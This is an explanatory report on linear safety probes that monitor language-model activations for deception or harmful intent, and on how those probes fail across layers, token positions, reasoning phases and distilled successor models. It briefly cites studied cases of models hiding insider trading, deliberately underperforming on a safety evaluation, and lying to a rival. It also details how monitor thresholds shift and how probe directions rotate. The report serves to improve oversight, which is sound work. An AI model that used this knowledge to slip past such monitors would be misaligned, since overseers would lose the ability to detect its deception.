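# Robustness of Linear Safety Probes Across Token Positions, Layers and Reasoning Phases

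## Safety probes and the places they read

A safety probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and returns a score for some property that matters to safety, such as deception or harmful intent. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, describe probes as a standard tool for monitoring models in real time. Probes are appealing largely because they add almost no computation, since the model computes its activations anyway. The simplest probe that Wu and Wei trained on a model with 7 billion parameters has 3,584 weights.

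The model produces an activation at every layer for every token, but a probe learns from only a few of them. The rest of this report is about whether the probe still works on the others.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay out the computation. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The attention block brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward block transforms the vector at a single token. Both blocks add their output to what is already there. For token i at layer l:

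x(i, after attention) = x(i, l − 1) + attention output

x(i, l) = x(i, after attention) + feed-forward output

This running sum is the residual stream. Most probes read its activation, which is its value for one token after one layer. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's activation into a probability for every possible next token and samples one.

Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activation at the tenth token does not depend on the eleventh. Only the last token can attend to the whole input, and *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason to look there for any computation that depends on all of it. A probe at an earlier token may miss something because the relevant words come later.

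A site is a combination of a layer and a token position. A model with 80 layers has 80,000 sites in a 1,000-token conversation. The residual stream has the same number of coordinates at every site, so a probe fitted at layer 12 can score an activation from layer 40, although the score may not mean anything.

### Prompt, reasoning and answer

Language models process a prompt and generate a response in two stages, which *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of memory management for language models, calls prefill and decode. In prefill, the model processes the prompt in one or a few passes, and each attention layer stores some intermediate results for every token. In decode, the model generates one token per step, and each new token attends to the stored results of all earlier tokens.

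A monitor that probes the prompt can stop a request before the model answers, because all the prompt's activations exist before the first token of the response. A probe on the response produces scores one token at a time, so an average over the whole response is available only once the response is finished.

Experimenters usually collect activations by running a finished transcript through the model in a single pass, rather than during generation. Apart from rounding, the activations are the same as they were during generation, because a token's activations don't depend on later tokens. Experimenters can also insert a response that the model didn't write. This makes it easier to build matched examples, but the activations then come from text that the model might not have produced by itself.

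Reasoning models add another division, between reasoning and final answer, so the text has three phases: prompt, reasoning and final answer. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes these models as generating long chains of reasoning before a final answer. In an example from *Not All Thoughts are Generated Equal* (2025), the prompt asks DeepSeek-R1 for the sum of 1 and 1. The reasoning covers a pair of apples, the possibility that the question is about binary numbers, and a count on the fingers. Then a marker opens the answer, which is 2. The model generates both the reasoning and the answer during decode, as *ThinKV* (2025) explains, so the machinery is the same for both. But the text's function changes, and often its style does too. The training data for a probe trained on polished answers therefore includes few sentences that begin "But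 wait".

### How to train a linear probe

A linear probe multiplies each coordinate x of an activation by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

s(x) = w · x + b

The weight vector w is the probe direction. The score measures how far the activation lies along that direction. Any component of the activation at right angles to w has no effect on the score.

To find w and b, a researcher collects labelled examples, such as deceptive and honest responses, and records the activations at a chosen site. The most common method is logistic regression, which converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1 using the logistic function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and finds the w and b whose probabilities best match the labels. A penalty on large weights keeps the probe from fitting noise. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) uses this method to detect harmful behaviour by AI agents, after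 standardising the activations, which means rescaling each coordinate using its average and spread in the training data. Those averages become part of the probe, so at a site where typical activations are different, the rescaling is wrong even before the weights are applied.

The other common method needs no search. Take the average activation of the positive examples, μ⁺, and that of the negative ones, μ⁻, and subtract:

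w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

A natural boundary between the classes lies halfway between the two averages, so b = −w · (μ⁺ + μ⁻)/2. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses this boundary.

Difference of means and logistic regression can give quite different directions from the same data. Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain why in *The Geometry of Truth* with a simple geometric scenario, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose activations have two coordinates, with true statements at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0). An unrelated feature, perhaps the topic, adds between −2 and 2 times (1, 1) to each statement, equally in both classes. The class averages do not move, so the difference of means is (2, 0), exactly the direction of truth. But a true statement with −1.5 times the unrelated feature lands at (−0.5, −1.5), and this probe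 classifies it as false. Logistic regression with a light penalty settles near the direction (1, −1), where the unrelated feature cancels out and the classes separate perfectly.

Logistic regression can classify its training data better than the difference of means does, even when its direction deviates from that of the feature it is supposed to detect. Its direction also depends on where the unrelated feature happened to lie. In their experiments, Marks and Tegmark found the two methods about equally accurate, including on new kinds of statement, but intervening along the difference-of-means direction changed the model's output more.

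Fitting such classifiers layer by layer goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They worked on image recognition rather than language, and compared probes to thermometers that take the temperature at many places without disturbing what they measure. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, probe error fell from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block and almost never rose along the way.

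Alain and Bengio explain that the network makes information about the image easier for a linear classifier to use, even though later layers cannot contain more of it than the image itself. A failed linear probe therefore does not prove that the information is absent. Because they fitted a new probe at every layer, their curves show how readable the categories are at each depth, but not whether a single probe would have worked throughout.

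### Scores, thresholds and errors

A probe flags a response as deceptive when the response's score exceeds a chosen threshold. Suppose four deceptive responses score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and four honest ones score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.5, the probe flags three of the four deceptive responses and one of the four honest ones, a false positive rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false positive, but the probe then misses half of the deceptive responses.

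AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. In the example, the deceptive response scores higher than the honest one in 13 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 13/16, or about 0.81. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

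AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't reflect some failures that would ruin a monitor. Adding 0.5 to all eight scores leaves AUROC at 0.81, but the old threshold of 0.5 now flags everything. Flipping the sign of every score lowers AUROC to 0.19, which is still far from chance because the scores carry the same information in reverse order.

Shifted scores are a practical problem. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes that detect harmful requests and reports that a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful.

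### A deception probe, step by step

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) built a probe that later studies often copy or use as a baseline. They were concerned that a model could write harmless-looking text while its internal reasoning was misaligned. They worked with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a chat model with 80 layers.

One of their two training sets consists of contrasting pairs. In each pair, one instruction tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one. Both are followed by the same factual statement, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, which the researchers supply as the model's response. Because the words of the response are identical within each pair, any difference between the activations over them must come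 from the instruction, carried forward by attention.

Every step from here on involves a choice of site:

- **Which part of the text.** The probe trains on the response alone. The instruction contains the label in plain words, so a probe on those tokens could succeed by recognising "honest" and "deceptive".
- **Which tokens of the response.** The last five tokens drop out. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, who built on the method, explain that the cut comes before the statement resolves into something true or false, which pushes the probe towards the intent set up by the instruction. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, cut five words instead in their own version, with 306 true facts.
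- **Which layer.** The probe reads the residual stream at layer 22 of 80, a little over a quarter of the way up.
- **Which tokens at test time.** The probe scores each token of a response, and the mean of those scores is the score of the response. Other ways of pooling exist, and they can change the result.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe in situations much more complex than statements about whales, including one where the model conceals insider trading and another where it deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation. The probe separated honest from deceptive responses with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. When they set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary chat unrelated to deception, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

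These are strong results for a weighted sum trained on a few hundred short facts. However, the 1% is a false positive rate on unrelated chat, and an honest answer given under pressure to lie may well score higher than a request for a recipe. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged the performance insufficient for a robust defence.

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, later rebuilt the probe on the same model and layer. On a test set of role-playing scenarios, it had an AUROC of 0.963 but caught only 86.7% of deceptive responses at 1% false positives. They report that this matches the original result on that test set, so the 95% to 99% range evidently does not cover every case. The recipe does less well on other models. For Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, Casademunt and colleagues tried every layer and ten wordings of the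 instruction and settled on layer 47, but reached only 0.791 on the same scenarios. On Google's smaller Gemma 2 9B, the probe that Natarajan and colleagues trained with the original instructions scored 0.374 on one set of lies told under pressure, worse than guessing. It also flagged much innocent fiction.

Other researchers have probed different tokens and layers. Marks and Tegmark read activations at the punctuation mark ending a statement, because activations on the final word sometimes reflected the word itself more than the truth of the sentence. Wu and Wei compared a probe on the last token of the prompt with one that reads every layer at every token. Bajwa and Poesio chose the layer using training data. In a 32-layer model, this gave layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy (siding with a user over the truth) and 20 for high-stakes situations.

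Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different instructions, facts, layers and selections of tokens. The wording of the instruction accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, the layer for 2.7% and the selection of tokens for 0.6%. This suggests that developers have some freedom in choosing where to train a probe, although the study tried only three layers. Because each combination had its own newly trained probe, the result doesn't show how well a probe works on a layer or part of the text it wasn't trained on.

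Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their probe on the first part of short factual statements, at a single layer. A deployed model reads long documents and tool outputs, then writes pages of reasoning and an answer, and signs of deception could appear in any of this text. Monitoring therefore routinely applies a probe trained at a few sites to thousands of others. What has to be true of a model's activations for the same weights and threshold to work at those sites?

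## What it means for a probe to transfer

A probe transfers if it still works, unchanged, at a site or in a phase of the text that it wasn't trained on. "Unchanged" means that the weights, the constant, any rescaling of the activations and, for a monitor, the threshold all stay the same. How well the probe should work is less clear, because probing is harder at some sites than at others. If a deception probe trained at layer 22 has an AUROC of 0.80 at layer 60, it may have transferred poorly, or 0.80 may be the best that any linear probe can do there.

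The baseline is therefore a native probe, trained at the test site and scored on held-out examples. If the native probe at layer 60 reaches 0.81, moving the probe there lost almost nothing. If the native probe reaches 0.99, the moved probe misses most of what a linear probe could have picked up.

A transfer matrix collects these comparisons in a table, with a row for each training site, a column for each test site, and the probe's performance in each cell. The native probes lie on the diagonal. Neuroscientists make the same kind of table with time points instead of sites, and call the method cross-temporal decoding.

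In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an 8-layer transformer to solve Sudoku puzzles. At each layer, they then trained 243 linear probes, one for every question of the form "is there already a 7 in this row?" (or column, or box). Probes from layers 4 to 7 worked almost perfectly on each other's layers. Probes from layers 1 to 3 failed at every later layer, and they concluded that the model has not yet computed the state of the board in those early layers. Failure to transfer isn't enough to support this conclusion, since an early layer might encode the board in some other way. Telling the two explanations apart also requires the early probes' accuracy on the layers they were trained on.

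### The geometry of a transferred probe

Suppose that at the test site, the mean activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative examples is a vector d, and that the activations in each class follow a Gaussian distribution around their mean, with standard deviation σ in every direction. The probe was trained at another site and has direction w. We can take w to have length 1 because rescaling the weights doesn't change the order of the scores.

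The average scores of the two classes then differ by w · d, and the scores within each class have standard deviation σ. Dividing one by the other gives the standardised separation:

D = w · d / σ = |d| cos θ / σ

Here θ is the angle between the probe direction and d. To get the AUROC, draw one positive and one negative example at random and subtract their scores. The difference has average w · d. Its standard deviation is σ√2, because the variances of the two scores add up. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

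AUROC = Φ(D / √2)

Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. With |d| = 4 and σ = 1, the formula gives the following.

| Angle θ | Separation D | AUROC | Errors at the old threshold | Positives caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 4.00 | 0.998 | 2.3% | 95% |
| 35° | 3.28 | 0.990 | 5.1% | 83% |
| 60° | 2.00 | 0.921 | 16% | 37% |
| 90° | 0 | 0.500 | 50% | 1% |
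| 120° | −2.00 | 0.079 | 84% | under 0.001% |

The fourth column assumes that the threshold lies halfway between the classes and that the halfway point has the same score at the new site as at the original one. The last column assumes that someone has reset the threshold at the new site.

AUROC is not very sensitive to rotation, at least when the classes start far apart. A probe can be 35° off and lose less than 0.01 AUROC. But a monitor has to work at a low false positive rate, where the same rotation lowers detection by 12 percentage points. At 60°, the monitor misses almost two thirds of what it should catch, even though AUROC is still 0.92.

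Transfer depends on the spread of activations along w as well as on the angle. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so σ in the formula has to be measured along w. If that spread doubles at the new site while the directions stay aligned, D falls from 4 to 2 and the AUROC falls to 0.92, the same as if the direction had turned by 60°.

If the directions stay aligned but the same vector m is added to every activation at the new site, positive and negative alike, every score moves by w · m. This could happen if all the activations there shared some component related to style or position. The order of the scores doesn't change, so AUROC stays at 0.998. But if w · m is 2, the negative examples, which used to average 2 below the threshold, now average exactly on it, and the false positive rate rises from about 2% to 50%.

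A shift of 2 in the other direction would be harder to notice. The monitor would produce almost no false positives, but it would miss half of the positives.

### Four causes of failure

A low score at a new site can have four different causes, and each calls for a different repair.

| Cause | Native probe | Transferred probe's AUROC | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Poor | Near 0.5 | Read another site |
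| Rotated direction | Good | Lower than the native probe's | Train a new probe |
| Shifted scores | Good | Like the native probe's | Reset the threshold |
| Reversed sign | Good | Well below 0.5 | Train on both contexts |

Several causes can act at once, but some can be measured separately. The gap in AUROC between the native and the transferred probe measures how much performance the transferred probe loses by using the wrong direction. The errors due to the shift are the ones that disappear when the threshold is reset.

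**Missing information.** If a native probe fails too, the information may be absent, it may be hard to read linearly, or the text so far may not settle the question. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) shows how much this can matter in small transformers that combine the results of several scientific studies into one estimate. To weigh the studies properly, the model has to infer how much the true effect varies between them, because its input doesn't state this.

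A probe can score lower on new data because the input allows less accurate predictions, even if the model's representation is undamaged. Garg scored the probes by R², the share of the variation in a quantity that a prediction explains. On a new kind of data, R² for the total weight of the studies fell from 0.64 to 0.40, and the largest model's own predictions became much worse. Garg had generated the data and could therefore calculate the best score possible from the full input, which had also fallen, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probes covered 78% of the range between a floor, the score from a few simple inputs alone, and this ceiling before the change, and 82% after it.

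Nobody can calculate such a ceiling for deception in ordinary text, but the point still applies to token positions. Ten words into a response, a lie and an honest answer may be identical, in which case a low score does not indicate a flaw in the probe.

**Rotated direction.** If the native probe works and the transferred one does much worse, the angle between their weight vectors is a poor test of whether the direction has rotated, because even probes trained at the same site can differ by a wide angle. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) trained five versions of each of 150 probes, at the same site and on overlapping sets of questions. The two least similar versions of a probe typically had a cosine of 0.82 to 0.84, an angle of 33° to 35°.

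The cause is probably logistic regression's sensitivity to unrelated features, which Marks and Tegmark described. The difference between the class averages was far more stable, with a cosine of 0.99 in the same comparison, so it is better to compare that difference across sites.

**Shifted scores.** Kniazev and Fijalkow trained probes on the Sudoku model at the marker that ends the puzzle's clues, then applied them unchanged as the model filled in the grid. Exact-match accuracy, which requires a whole group of answers to be right, fell steadily towards zero, but the AUROC of the middle-layer probes stayed at 1.0 throughout. The constants in the probes came from much emptier boards than those late in the solution, where almost every row contains almost every digit.

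A probe's scores can shift so much at a new site that the old threshold fails, even though the probe still ranks harmful examples above harmless ones. A transfer matrix of accuracies would show this as a complete failure to transfer, while a matrix of AUROCs would not show it at all, so evaluating a monitor requires both metrics. Resetting the threshold to a chosen false positive rate is fairly easy because it requires only harmless examples from the new site.

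**Reversed sign.** An AUROC far below 0.5 suggests that the probe still picks up something relevant, but with the opposite meaning. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, produced this on purpose. The system prompt contained a secret bit, 0 or 1, and training rewarded Gemma 2 9B for reporting it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. After training, the model lied to the rival in every evaluated trial. A probe trained to read the true bit on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low AUROC does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

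With allies, the true bit and the answer that the task calls for are always the same, so a probe trained only on allies could be reading either one. The second probe's training data also included rivals, for whom the two are always opposite, but it had about twice as many examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. It does show that the model's activations contained the true bit, although the model may simply have kept a copy of it from the prompt.

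Flipping the first probe's sign would correct it for rivals but make it wrong for allies. A monitor used in both contexts needs a direction that works in both, including when the meaning reverses mid-conversation.

Jayabahu's experiments also give a reason to be careful with native probes. For 14 variants of the system prompt given to Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared a new probe trained on each variant's ally conversations with one fixed probe used for all of them. On one variant, the new probe scored 0.080 with rivals and the fixed probe 0.986, although both were perfect on held-out ally conversations. A native probe is a fair basis for comparison only if its training examples distinguish the property from its look-alikes.

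A score below 0.5 is not always a reversal. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) had a model extract claims from biographies containing a wrong year, and used a probe to detect when the model had replaced that year with the one it remembered. Yen had trained the probe on a different dataset, at the last token of the prompt, and tested it at the last token of each claim. It scored 0.98 at the final layer, but 0.22 and 0.18 at two early layers.

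Yen then scored the same claims with 1,000 random directions. On a comparison of 170 claims, 95% of these directions had AUROCs between 0.09 and 0.91 at the final layer, and the range was wide at every other layer too. If activations within each class spread equally in all directions, as the formula assumes, such a wide range would be very unlikely, because a random direction in thousands of dimensions is almost at right angles to d. Yen suggests, but has not tested, that a few very high-variance directions happen to separate such small, structured sets.

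The two low scores fell within the range of scores from random directions, so they are not evidence of reversal. The high scores are also suspect, because after correction for the number of layers tested, only the final layer beat the random directions, and only for some ways of drawing them. Yen also found a simpler cause of below-chance scores. The training data came in pairs of near-identical examples with opposite labels, and splitting pairs between the training and test sets lowered accuracy at one layer to 24%. Keeping the pairs together brought it back to 56%.

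### Probes moved to a successor model

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* measured how large the rotations are and how much they reduce performance for probes that detect harmful requests. It studied transfer between models rather than between sites, but the geometry is the same.

The study trained a probe on each of four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied it, at the same layer, to two successors of that model. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a reasoning model made by distillation, in which the base model is trained on text written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1. The probes' training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, such as killing a Python process and killing a person.

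The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 30° to 35° under distillation and by 17° to 34° in the chat models. AUROC, which was between 0.88 and 0.93 on the base models, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on their successors. On prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

Part of the explanation is that the successors were slightly easier to read. In all eight cases, a native probe on the successor did better than the base model's probe had done on the base model, so a transferred probe could score somewhat below the native one and still match the base model's result. The rotation also did less harm than the formula predicts. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its distilled successor, the native AUROC was 0.881, which corresponds to a separation D of 1.67. A rotation of 34.9° should reduce D to 1.37 and the AUROC to about 0.83, but the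 transferred probe scored 0.875.

In all four distilled models, the probe kept 88% to 98% of the native separation, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angle. Some of the rotation is probably at right angles to the probe's weights, so it doesn't affect the score. The evidence for this is weak, since it comes from four pairs of models and the chat models show no consistent pattern.

Distillation also rotated 38 control directions by amounts comparable to the harmfulness direction, so the effect was not specific to harmfulness. The study built these controls in the same way, but from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How".

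The thresholds transferred much less well. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 38% to 68% of the benign but harmful-sounding OR-Bench prompts on the distilled models, compared with 29% to 42% on the base models. The scores had shifted, even though AUROC was almost unchanged.

Changing the dataset hurt detection even more. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic ones in OR-Bench. Resetting the threshold would only partly fix this, because AUROC was also lower on OR-Bench, between 0.67 and 0.84 on the base models.

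### Why directions might line up

The definition of a linear probe does not guarantee that a concept has the same direction in two contexts. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, worked out when training produces such alignment in a very simple network. The network learns about objects that are square or circular and red or blue. One vector leads from the average red circle to the average red square, and another does the same for blue objects. Their alignment, α, is the cosine of the angle between them.

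The authors first show why α matters for probes. If a probe separates squares from circles along the red vector, its error rate on blue objects is approximately

error ≈ Φ(−α |u| / 2σ)

where u is the blue vector and σ the spread of the blue scores along the probe. This is the geometry of the earlier example again, and with |u| = 4 and σ = 1 it gives the column of errors at the old threshold. At α = −1 the two vectors lie on the same line and point in opposite directions, so the probe calls blue squares circles.

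Their main result concerns the value that α reaches at the end of training. Let ν be the strength of the pattern that depends on particular combinations of shape and colour, divided by the strength of the pattern that depends on shape alone. There is one such ratio for the inputs, νₓ, and one for the targets that the network learns to produce, νᵧ. Then

α = (1 − √(νₓνᵧ)) / (1 + √(νₓνᵧ))

If either ratio is zero, the alignment is perfect. If both are 1/4, α is 0.6, which corresponds to an angle of 53°. If their product is greater than 1, α is negative and a transferred probe does worse than chance.

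For a safety probe, shape could stand for deceptive or honest, and colour for reasoning or final answer. A probe would then transfer between the two phases to the extent that deception makes the same difference in both, either in the text itself or in what the model has to predict from it. I treat this as an analogy because the formula holds for a two-layer linear network with two binary concepts and a good deal of symmetry.

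With ReLU, a common nonlinearity, clean targets no longer guarantee alignment. Yang and colleagues also point out that the targets in next-token prediction are noisy. The theory compares contexts within one layer, so it doesn't establish whether a probe from layer 12 should work at layer 40.

The theory predicts that nonlinearities weaken alignment. Yang and colleagues tested this in one experiment on a language model, Gemma 4. They removed the nonlinearity from one block and measured how well probes transferred for 18 bilingual concepts, such as the difference between an English word and its Spanish translation. Transfer improved or stayed the same for 17 of them, but the average gain in accuracy was only about one percentage point.

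### Probes that read format or position

Even at its training site, a probe may have picked up something that merely accompanies the intended property. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-14B to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning. They used 250 questions of each type, with a different benchmark for each type, and the probes reached 100% accuracy at layer 32 of 40. They then subtracted from the activations everything a linear model could predict from three features of format: the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

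The paper's title overstates what this experiment can support. Each type of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so knowing the benchmark is the same as knowing the type. Subtracting everything associated with the benchmark therefore also removes any real signal of reasoning type, and accuracy was almost certain to fall to chance. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may remove genuine signal, and they leave the milder test, without the benchmark label, to later work. The experiment does establish that the original 100% accuracy was not evidence of a representation of reasoning types.

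A safety probe has the same problem if its deceptive examples come from role-play and its honest ones from ordinary chat. In a new phase of the text, format may no longer correlate with the label. The probe's AUROC then falls towards 0.5 while a native probe does well, just as it would if the direction had rotated. If the correlation reverses, the result looks like a reversed sign. Training on matched examples, such as the pairs of identical statements that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used, guards against this.

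Another safeguard is to compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the text. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, a classifier based on short sequences of characters had an AUROC of 0.73 on XSTest, while every probe had at least 0.88. On OR-Bench, the classifier had 0.64 and the weakest probe 0.67, so simple text patterns were enough to match most of that probe's performance.

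Position is a similar shortcut. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested which moments in a chain of reasoning contain enough information to solve the problem. They copied the activation at each token into a second run, in which the model had to answer at once, and labelled the activation by whether the answer was correct. Early activations tend to produce correct answers more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position in the chain, without detecting anything about the solution.

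To measure the effect of position, they trained control probes on labels shuffled only among activations at the same position. This preserved each position's success rate but randomized which questions succeeded there, so the control probes could learn only the effect of position. On Llama 3.1 8B, the control probes averaged an AUROC of 0.552, while the real probes averaged 0.836. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the averages were 0.532 and 0.796.

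Part of the advantage remained when the task changed. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested each probe on all 25 tasks. On tasks other than the probe's own, the average AUROC for Llama was 0.663, compared with 0.518 for the controls. Position therefore explains little of the result, though the shuffling can't rule out other shortcuts, such as the kind of word at each token.

The same control would also be useful for a deception probe that scores every token of a response. If the lies in its training data usually come near the end of a response, a high AUROC across tokens may come partly from detecting how close each token is to the end.

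## Stable and changing population codes in the brain

Neuroscientists faced the problem of transfer before language model researchers did. They train decoders, usually linear ones, to read information such as a remembered location from the firing rates of many neurons, then test whether a decoder trained at one moment works at another.

Much of the evidence comes from studies of working memory, the ability to hold something in mind for a few seconds. In a typical experiment, a monkey looks at the centre of a screen while a spot appears briefly somewhere around it. After a delay of a few seconds, the monkey has to look at where the spot was. It usually gets this right, so its brain must retain the location during the delay. The neurons could represent it in the same way throughout, or in a way that keeps changing.

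### Cross-temporal decoding

Researchers use cross-temporal decoding to distinguish stable codes from dynamic ones. They divide each trial into short windows, train one decoder per window, and test each decoder on every window of held-out trials. In the resulting transfer matrix, a stable code appears as a square block of high accuracy, because a decoder trained at any time in the stable period works throughout it. A dynamic code produces high accuracy only in a band along the diagonal, where the training and test times are close together.

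Here is such a matrix with invented numbers, for a task with four possible locations, where guessing gives 25%.

| Trained at | Tested at 0.1 s | Tested at 0.4 s | Tested at 1.5 s | Tested at 2.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 80% | 32% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.4 s | 32% | 80% | 35% | 30% |
| 1.5 s | 25% | 35% | 80% | 78% |
| 2.5 s | 25% | 30% | 78% | 80% |

Each decoder reaches 80% accuracy at its own time, so the location is equally easy to decode at all four times. The two early decoders fail at almost all other times, but the two late ones are interchangeable, so the code is dynamic at first and then stable.

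In *Dynamic Coding for Cognitive Control in Prefrontal Cortex* (2013), Stokes, Kusunoki and colleagues taught two monkeys to pair three cues with three targets. They recorded 627 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain long linked to working memory. A decoder trained on activity from 100 to 150 milliseconds after the cue appeared could identify the cue only until about 200 milliseconds. After that it was no better than guessing, but decoders trained at those later times did well, so the neurons still carried the information and must have changed how they encoded it. By 400 milliseconds the code had settled, and a decoder trained then kept working into the delay after the cue.

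Others found a dynamic code before Stokes and colleagues. *Stable and Dynamic Coding for Working Memory in Primate Prefrontal Cortex* (Spaak, Watanabe and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier evidence from a task in which animals matched stimuli by category. The method is also called temporal generalisation, which *From Thought to Action* (Zhang, Lévy and colleagues, 2025) credits to a 2014 paper by King and Dehaene.

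Lower accuracy away from the diagonal doesn't by itself show that the code has changed, because the test moment may simply be noisier. Spaak and colleagues used a stricter rule. They split the trials into two halves and calculated, in each half, how much every neuron's firing differed between two locations. They then correlated these differences across neurons, taking one half at time t₁ and the other at time t₂. The code counts as dynamic only if the resulting correlation, r(t₁, t₂), is lower than both values on the diagonal:

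r(t₁, t₂) < r(t₁, t₁) and r(t₁, t₂) < r(t₂, t₂)

To see why both conditions matter, suppose that the same pattern is present at both times, but with more noise at t₂. The expected correlation is then the geometric mean of the two diagonal values:

r(t₁, t₂) = √(r(t₁, t₁) × r(t₂, t₂))

If the diagonal values are 0.9 and 0.4, this gives 0.6. That is well below 0.9 but still above 0.4, so the code correctly counts as stable. Under the first condition alone, it would have counted as dynamic.

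Another advantage of this measure is that a shift common to all locations can't be mistaken for a change of direction, because subtracting one location's activity from another's cancels the shift. Many other studies report the accuracy of a fixed decoder, which can fall because of either a shift or a change of direction.

### A changing code for a simple memory

Stokes and colleagues had used a fairly demanding task, and the code might have changed because the monkeys had to turn a cue into a target. Spaak and colleagues therefore used a simple task, remembering a location. In one experiment, they analysed 698 neurons from two monkeys, with four locations and a fixed delay of 3 seconds. In another, they analysed 139 neurons from two other monkeys, with eight locations and a delay of unpredictable length.

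The code was dynamic in both experiments while the spot was visible and shortly afterwards. It became stable about 1 second after the spot appeared in the first experiment and after about 0.8 seconds in the second. In the first experiment, it changed again when the monkey moved its eyes.

Different neurons became active at different times, and some changed their preferred location, the one to which they responded most. In the first experiment, 83 of the 324 location-sensitive neurons changed their preferred location at some point in the trial. Within the delay, only 10 of 189 did, about as many as expected by chance. Spaak and colleagues also simulated a population in which every neuron kept the same preferred location. The simulated population's code still changed over time, though less, so differences in when neurons were active account for a good part of the effect.

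Spaak and colleagues measured the distance between the activity patterns for each pair of the eight locations, once in the early cue period and once in the delay. The two sets of 28 distances correlated at 0.91. Locations with similar patterns early on still had similar patterns later, even though the patterns themselves had changed.

Similarly, turning a map on a table preserves the distances between towns, but "up" no longer means north. A stable geometry therefore doesn't keep a fixed decoder accurate, although it could reduce the number of labelled examples needed to train a new one, because a few known locations might be enough to work out the rotation. A probe that separates deceptive from honest text would benefit less, because two classes have only one distance between them, which leaves little geometry to preserve.

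### The case for persistent codes

*Persistent Activity During Working Memory From Front to Back* (Curtis and Sprague, 2021) reviews an older, well-supported picture that dynamic coding complicates. Since the early 1970s, researchers have recorded prefrontal neurons that keep firing throughout the delay. Each neuron typically responds to only one or two of the possible locations. The activity lasts as long as the delay, whether 3 seconds or 6, and is weaker before the animal makes a mistake.

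The standard explanation is that neurons responding to the same location excite one another and suppress the rest, so a "bump" of activity sustains itself. If the bump drifts slightly to one side, the remembered location should drift with it. Recordings support this, since small biases in the population's activity predict the direction of the monkey's errors. A single decoder could read such a bump at any time during the delay.

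Persistent firing also varies by brain region. According to Curtis and Sprague, about 10% of neurons show delay activity in the part of monkey prefrontal cortex that researchers usually record from, compared with about 50% in the frontal eye field, which helps control eye movements, and in the parietal area LIP. A neuron could keep firing while its preferred location changed, so persistent firing doesn't guarantee a stable code. Still, results from one small part of the brain may overstate how much codes change in general.

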